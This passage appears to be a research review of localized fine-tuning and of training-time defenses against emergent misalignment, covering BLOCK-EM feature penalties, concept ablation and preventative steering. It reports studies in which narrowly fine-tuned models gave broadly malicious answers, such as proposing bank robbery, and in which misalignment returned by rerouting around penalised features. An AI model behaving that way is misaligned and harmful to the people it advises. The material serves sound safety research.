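| Basis for the selection | BOOL, single weights | Arithmetic, single weights | BOOL, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
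| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Original model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Probing model | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Extrapolated model | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Unlike many of the experiments on located training, this one shows a large advantage over a random selection. Most of the improvement on arithmetic came from localizing in the probing model, which needs no extrapolation. With LoRA, extrapolation added only 0.4 points to that. On language understanding, all the methods were within 2.3 points of each other. (The paper's two tables differ by exactly ten points on the scores of the extrapolation method there, so one of them probably contains an error.)

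Full fine-tuning, the baseline without selection, is suspiciously weak. It scored 15.7% on arithmetic, where guessing among seven options would give 14.3%. Wang and colleagues' full fine-tuning of a much smaller model reached 79% to 100% on their arithmetic tasks. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, and a better one for full fine-tuning might have closed much of its gap with the selective methods. The learning rate for full fine-tuning doesn't explain the advantage over random selection, though every selection might also do better with its own learning rate.

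In a separate comparison with published methods, extrapolation with LoRA scored 100% on arithmetic, and the closest published method, CircuitLoRA, scored 98.6%. Extrapolation also scored about two points higher than CircuitLoRA on retained abilities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA itself may account for much of the difference between these two methods and the others. They describe all the published methods as relying on the current model, but CircuitLoRA as originally designed needs a circuit from a trained model. They don't report scores on retained abilities for the random, static and probing selections, so it is unclear whether better prediction protects other abilities.

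### Harder tasks, larger models and cost

Extrapolating beyond the probing model helps most on harder problems. When Chen and colleagues lengthened the arithmetic problems to seven digits or six steps, accuracy fell steeply with static and probing localization but much less with extrapolation. They suggest that harder tasks require larger weight changes, which leave both the original and the probing model further from the final one. For simple tasks and limited resources, they recommend static or probing localization.

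Extrapolation also gave the highest accuracy on five- and six-step arithmetic in Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-30B. Its total time for localization and training was close to the shortest among the methods compared, but localization time grew faster than model size. The probing run needs little compute because it uses so little data, and attribution patching also needs little.

All these tasks have single-token answers. Chen and colleagues list longer answers as an open problem, because a model might use different components at different points in a response. As of early December 2026, no independent replication seems to have appeared, so the main argument that static localization fails because circuits move and this proposed remedy both come largely from the same researchers.

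### How much of the final circuit it predicts

Chen and colleagues checked the predictions directly by comparing the 50 highest-ranked components with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. They used four tasks that the fine-tuned model had mastered: induction, gendered pronouns, IOI and completing Python documentation. The average overlap was 31% for rankings from extrapolation and 21% for rankings from either the original or the probing model.

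Extrapolation found about 15 of the 50 components, five more than static localization. Noise in the circuit search may explain some of the roughly 35 misses, but the paper doesn't measure that noise.

The comparison also favours extrapolation. Chen and colleagues chose the range of K for each task by checking which values gave the most overlap with the fully fine-tuned model, then reported overlap with that kind of model as evidence of success. Choosing K this way also requires a trained model, which was the original difficulty. It is a further problem for arithmetic and BOOL, which their fully fine-tuned models learned poorly.

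The model's initial accuracy on a task gives a rough guide for choosing K in advance. K between 10 and 80 worked best for tasks the model initially failed, and K below 10 worked best for tasks it already did fairly well. Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to predict K from the model's activations, but they trained it using overlap with fully fine-tuned models. K may not need to be exact. On arithmetic, one random K from the recommended range gave 99.5% accuracy, compared with 100% for the average of ten.

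Higher overlap doesn't necessarily mean much better training either. On BOOL, changing how K was predicted raised the overlap from 24% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 98.8% to 99.9%. Accuracy was already so high that this test could hardly show a benefit.

### Simpler alternatives

For the highest-ranked components, the part of the formula that depends on K was at least ten times as large as the current effect. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how the first training steps would change a component's effect. This suggests that a plain gradient might produce a similar ranking. In the earlier two-path example, ranking by gradient would have picked the path that the model needed but wasn't yet using.

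The evidence for this is mixed. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP, which uses gradients, with circuits found by Edge Pruning. Training the EAP circuit gave higher accuracy on gendered pronouns (91% against 84%) but not on arithmetic (73% against 74%). EAP's arithmetic circuit also changed less during training, which they interpret as a sign of foresight. But a circuit that changes less isn't necessarily a better choice, and accuracy was almost the same. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, two gradient-based methods reached 66% and 24% on arithmetic, compared with 44% for random weights. Neither paper tests ranking components simply by gradient size or by how much they changed in the probing run.

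Zhu and colleagues predicted which weights to train with RL before doing any training. They made a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix and called the largest weights in it principal weights. RL tends to update other weights instead. The mask that trained only the non-principal weights and those with small values, about 70% of the model, followed the course of unrestricted training more closely than any other mask they tried, including a random one of the same size. It also reached similar accuracy to unrestricted training. The mask that trained only the principal weights did worst. Supervised fine-tuning favours the principal weights, so a mask that suits one kind of training may be a poor choice for the other.

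Enlarging the trainable set is another way to include components that training might need later, but it helped little in the circuit-size experiment on arithmetic. A mask that leaves most of the model trainable also does little to restrict edits, which was its purpose.

Repeating the localization during training could keep a mask from going out of date. Li and colleagues' circuit-tuning already does this, and Zhu and colleagues suggest refreshing their masks as a next step. But neither they nor Chen and colleagues compared a refreshed mask with a fixed one, so the benefit remains unclear. Refreshing also won't help if the search measures only current effects. In the two-path example, the frozen path stays at zero throughout training, so every new ablation search would leave it out again. To find that path, the search would have to use gradients, or the trainer would have to unfreeze the whole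 model for a while before each new search.

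## Penalising internal features during training, and how the behaviour returns

All the methods so far use localization to choose which weights to train. C-ΔΘ, for example, strengthens refusals by training only a refusal circuit. The opposite approach is to find the internal features behind an unwanted behaviour and penalise the strengthening of those features during training. Every layer can still change, so the trainer no longer has to predict which components the model will need. The risk is that training produces the unwanted behaviour through features that the penalty doesn't cover.

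### Emergent misalignment

The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect.

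In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause this change.

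The effect can depend on incidental details of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response lengths largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately.

### Finding the features that cause it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activation h as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

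h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and its non-negative activation z measures how strongly the feature is present. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful training. They found a feature they call "toxic persona" that caused misalignment when added to the original model's activations and suppressed misalignment when subtracted from the misaligned models' activations.

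Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, turn this kind of search into a training method. They start with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned for one epoch on incorrect financial advice. Using an SAE with about 131,000 features at the output of layer 20 (of 32), and 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehaviour, the method

1. measures how much each feature's average activation differs between the two models, and takes the 250 that rose most and the 250 that fell most;
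2. tests each of these by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations without changing any weights;
3. shortlists up to 80 features and finds the strongest push for each that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent;
4. selects the 20 features that best repair misalignment at that strength.

A feature passes the steering test only if pushing the original model in the direction the feature moved during training induces misalignment, and pushing the misaligned model in the opposite direction repairs it. This filters out features that merely change alongside the behaviour.

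This test suits its purpose better than most localization methods do, because BLOCK-EM constrains the same activations that it tests.

### The one-sided penalty

During the actual fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model in training. The objective is

total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × blocking loss

where the blocking loss is the average, over the tokens of the training answers, of

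Σ max(0, z − z₀)² over features in K⁺ + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² over features in K⁻

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the original model. K⁺ contains the selected features whose activations rose during harmful training, and K⁻ contains those whose activations fell.

Suppose a feature in K⁺ has an activation of 0.20 in the original model. If training raises it to 0.23, the penalty is 0.03² = 0.0009, which adds 0.9 to the loss at λ = 1,000. If training lowers it to 0.10, the penalty is zero. The loss therefore penalises the model only for using the feature more than it originally did.

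### Results after one epoch

The test is demanding because the target task is itself harmful. The model has to learn to give bad financial advice without misbehaving elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained it on 5,900 examples and measured misalignment on 29 prompts not used in the search, with two other language models as judges.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised misalignment from 0% to 40%. With a penalty strength of λ = 1,000, misalignment was 21% and almost no answers were incoherent. With λ = 100,000, misalignment was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The model still learned to give bad financial advice across a wide range of penalty strengths.

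Penalising the same 20 features also worked with other training data. Across six domains, including legal advice and insecure code, setting λ to 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and success at the target task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. This λ came from a sweep on the same test prompts, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. Repeating the whole procedure on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

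Freezing layers 21 to 32 helped further. The blocking loss can only influence layers 1 to 20, so the later layers, unless frozen, can adapt to the fine-tuning data and partly undo the constraint. With them frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence.

The controls suggest that the choice of features matters. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. This is a fairly weak control, because many SAE features may never move during such training, and a feature that doesn't move triggers no penalty. In the models studied in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 7% to 27% of features changed their activation. A stricter control penalised the 20 features that had changed most, chosen without the steering test. It reduced misalignment, but much less than the full method did, which is good evidence that the steering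 test helps identify which features to penalise. Randomly swapping which features were in K⁺ and K⁻ also weakened the effect.

Misalignment fell as the penalty covered more features, with a sharp drop at about 13 features. No single feature accounted for the reduction, and the three features added just before the sharp drop did little when penalised alone.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives:

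- a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's;
- inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts and drops the request afterwards;
- preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait's direction to the activations during training;
- ordinary steering after training.

For a given level of success at the target task, BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than any of them.

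### Misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually came back even with strong penalties, reaching about 32% after two epochs at λ = 3,000. The blocking loss stayed near zero throughout, so the model had recovered the behaviour without strengthening the 20 features that had seemed to control it. Unlike self-repair, which happens without training, this rerouting develops as the weights change.

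They consider three explanations:

- **Feature drift.** The model's internal representations changed, so the 20 SAE features no longer mean what they did.
- **Uncovered directions.** Other directions in layer 20 can produce the same behaviour, and the penalty doesn't include them.
- **Later bypass.** Layers 21 to 32 learned to produce the behaviour from a layer-20 activation that looks harmless.

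The evidence against later bypass is strongest. Misalignment still returned when they froze layers 21 to 32, so those layers didn't have to change.

They also patched activations from the original model into the model whose misalignment had returned. In one experiment, they replaced the activations for the prompt, one layer at a time, and then let the model answer normally. Replacing them before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them in later layers. In the other, they replaced the layer-20 activation of each new token as the model wrote its answer. This eliminated misalignment, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, even though the later layers kept their new weights. The misaligned signal must already be present by layer 20.

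These experiments can't distinguish feature drift from uncovered directions, because under both explanations the signal is at or before layer 20. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the SAE could still reconstruct layer-20 activations accurately throughout the longer training, which is evidence against drift. But accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature kept its effect on behaviour. Repeating the steering test on the original 20 features in the retrained model would have checked this directly.

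A second search gave the best evidence that the penalty had left some directions uncovered. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the retrained model with the original and found a new set of 20 features in layer 20 that could also induce and repair misalignment. They scored each feature by adding the misalignment it could induce in the original model to the misalignment it could repair in the misaligned one. The new features were weaker alternatives to the penalised ones, averaging 14 percentage points compared with 24.

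A little geometry shows why a penalty might delay the behaviour without preventing it. Suppose later layers produce misaligned answers when the activation moves far enough along a direction u, and the penalty blocks movement along d, where

u = 0.8d + 0.6e

and e is at right angles to d. Without the penalty, the model can gain one unit along u by moving one unit in that direction. With d blocked, it can move along e instead, but each unit gains only 0.6, so it has to move 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 units. The alternative takes a larger change in the activation, which longer training can provide. Layer 20 has 4,096 dimensions, so 20 features leave many directions open.

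Adding newly found features to the penalty, for a total of 100, kept misalignment consistently lower across epochs and penalty strengths. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe this as a partial recovery of the blocking effect. They show the improvement in a graph but don't give a number for it. Some of it may come from penalising five times as many features. In their one-epoch tests, the size of the set mattered much more than which search had supplied the features, and they didn't run the longer training with 100 features from the first search alone.

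*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Soligo and colleagues suggesting that a model can become generally misaligned with smaller weight changes than it needs to misbehave in only one domain. If so, training on the bad advice steadily pushes the model towards broad misbehaviour, and penalising a few features does not remove that pressure.

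Freezing weights can fail in a similar way. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that freezing neurons identified as supporting refusal did not reliably preserve refusal through later fine-tuning.

### Deleting the direction or supplying it

Two related methods also change activations during training, but neither uses a penalty.

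Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), deletes the unwanted directions. It compares activations before and after fine-tuning, and a person or another model picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept. If these form the columns of a matrix Q, at right angles to each other and of length one, training replaces each activation with

h − QQᵀh

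If the unwanted direction is (1, 0), for example, CAFT changes an activation of (3, 4) to (0, 4) during training. The model has to learn the task without using that direction, and the deletion stops when training ends. CAFT is stricter than BLOCK-EM because it removes even the amount of the concept that the original model used. But it has the same gap as BLOCK-EM, since the model can still learn the behaviour through directions outside Q.

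Preventative steering, introduced by Chen and colleagues (2025) in their work on "persona vectors", does the reverse and adds the unwanted direction. Kaczér and colleagues computed a vector e for "evil" by averaging the model's activations while it answered questions under an evil system prompt and subtracting the average under a helpful one. During training, the activation becomes

h + αe

where α sets the strength. Suppose the training data call for one unit of the trait. If the vector already supplies that unit, the weights have no reason to learn it, and it disappears when the trainer removes the vector. Steering therefore reduces the pressure to learn the trait, whereas a penalty works against it. This might make rerouting less likely, but the same logic suggests that too large a vector could push the weights towards the opposite trait.

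Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B with four harmful datasets. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. Each percentage comes from a single run.

| Training data | General, ordinary training | General, with steering | Same domain, ordinary training | Same domain, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
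| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering cut general misalignment by 96.6% on average, but on three of the datasets it also stopped the model from fully learning the narrow task. Few developers would want a model to learn a task like giving bad legal advice, but the result suggests that steering can keep a model from learning part of what is in its training data. Steering didn't prevent learning on two harmless supervised tasks, and on one of them, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was higher with steering.

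In reinforcement learning on maths problems, however, steering led to much lower accuracy than ordinary training. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but the model ended at 38% with a strong evil vector and 66% with a weak one. This may be because the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement learning, so the vector also affects the material it learns from.

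Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing 5% ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, without constraining any internal feature. They chose examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment by 94.3% and preserved performance on the narrow task, although the answers were less coherent than with steering.

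Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared CAFT and preventative steering directly in *Inoculation Adapters*. In nine experiments on models from five families, the training data combined a trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, with one it should not, such as sycophancy or emergent misalignment. On average, preventative steering better balanced keeping the wanted trait with suppressing the unwanted one. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and this version of CAFT took its directions from a separate adapter trained on the unwanted trait, not from a model fine-tuned on the task. Nearly all the models were trained for a single epoch, when BLOCK-EM still worked well, so the comparison doesn't show whether either method keeps working over longer training.

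Preventative steering can preserve more of what a model learns in fine-tuning than steering the finished model does. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 new facts, which also made it more likely to invent answers. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy on the new facts to 93%. When they steered just enough to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training. Preventative steering also left MMLU scores unchanged.

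But safety can change even when exam scores stay stable. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the method on three models and also measured how often they complied with harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 72% to 4%, while the hallucination score fell much less, to 77%. The vector was meant to control hallucination but changed refusals more, although that change looks beneficial here. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that differed between benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one test and stayed at 48% on another. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.
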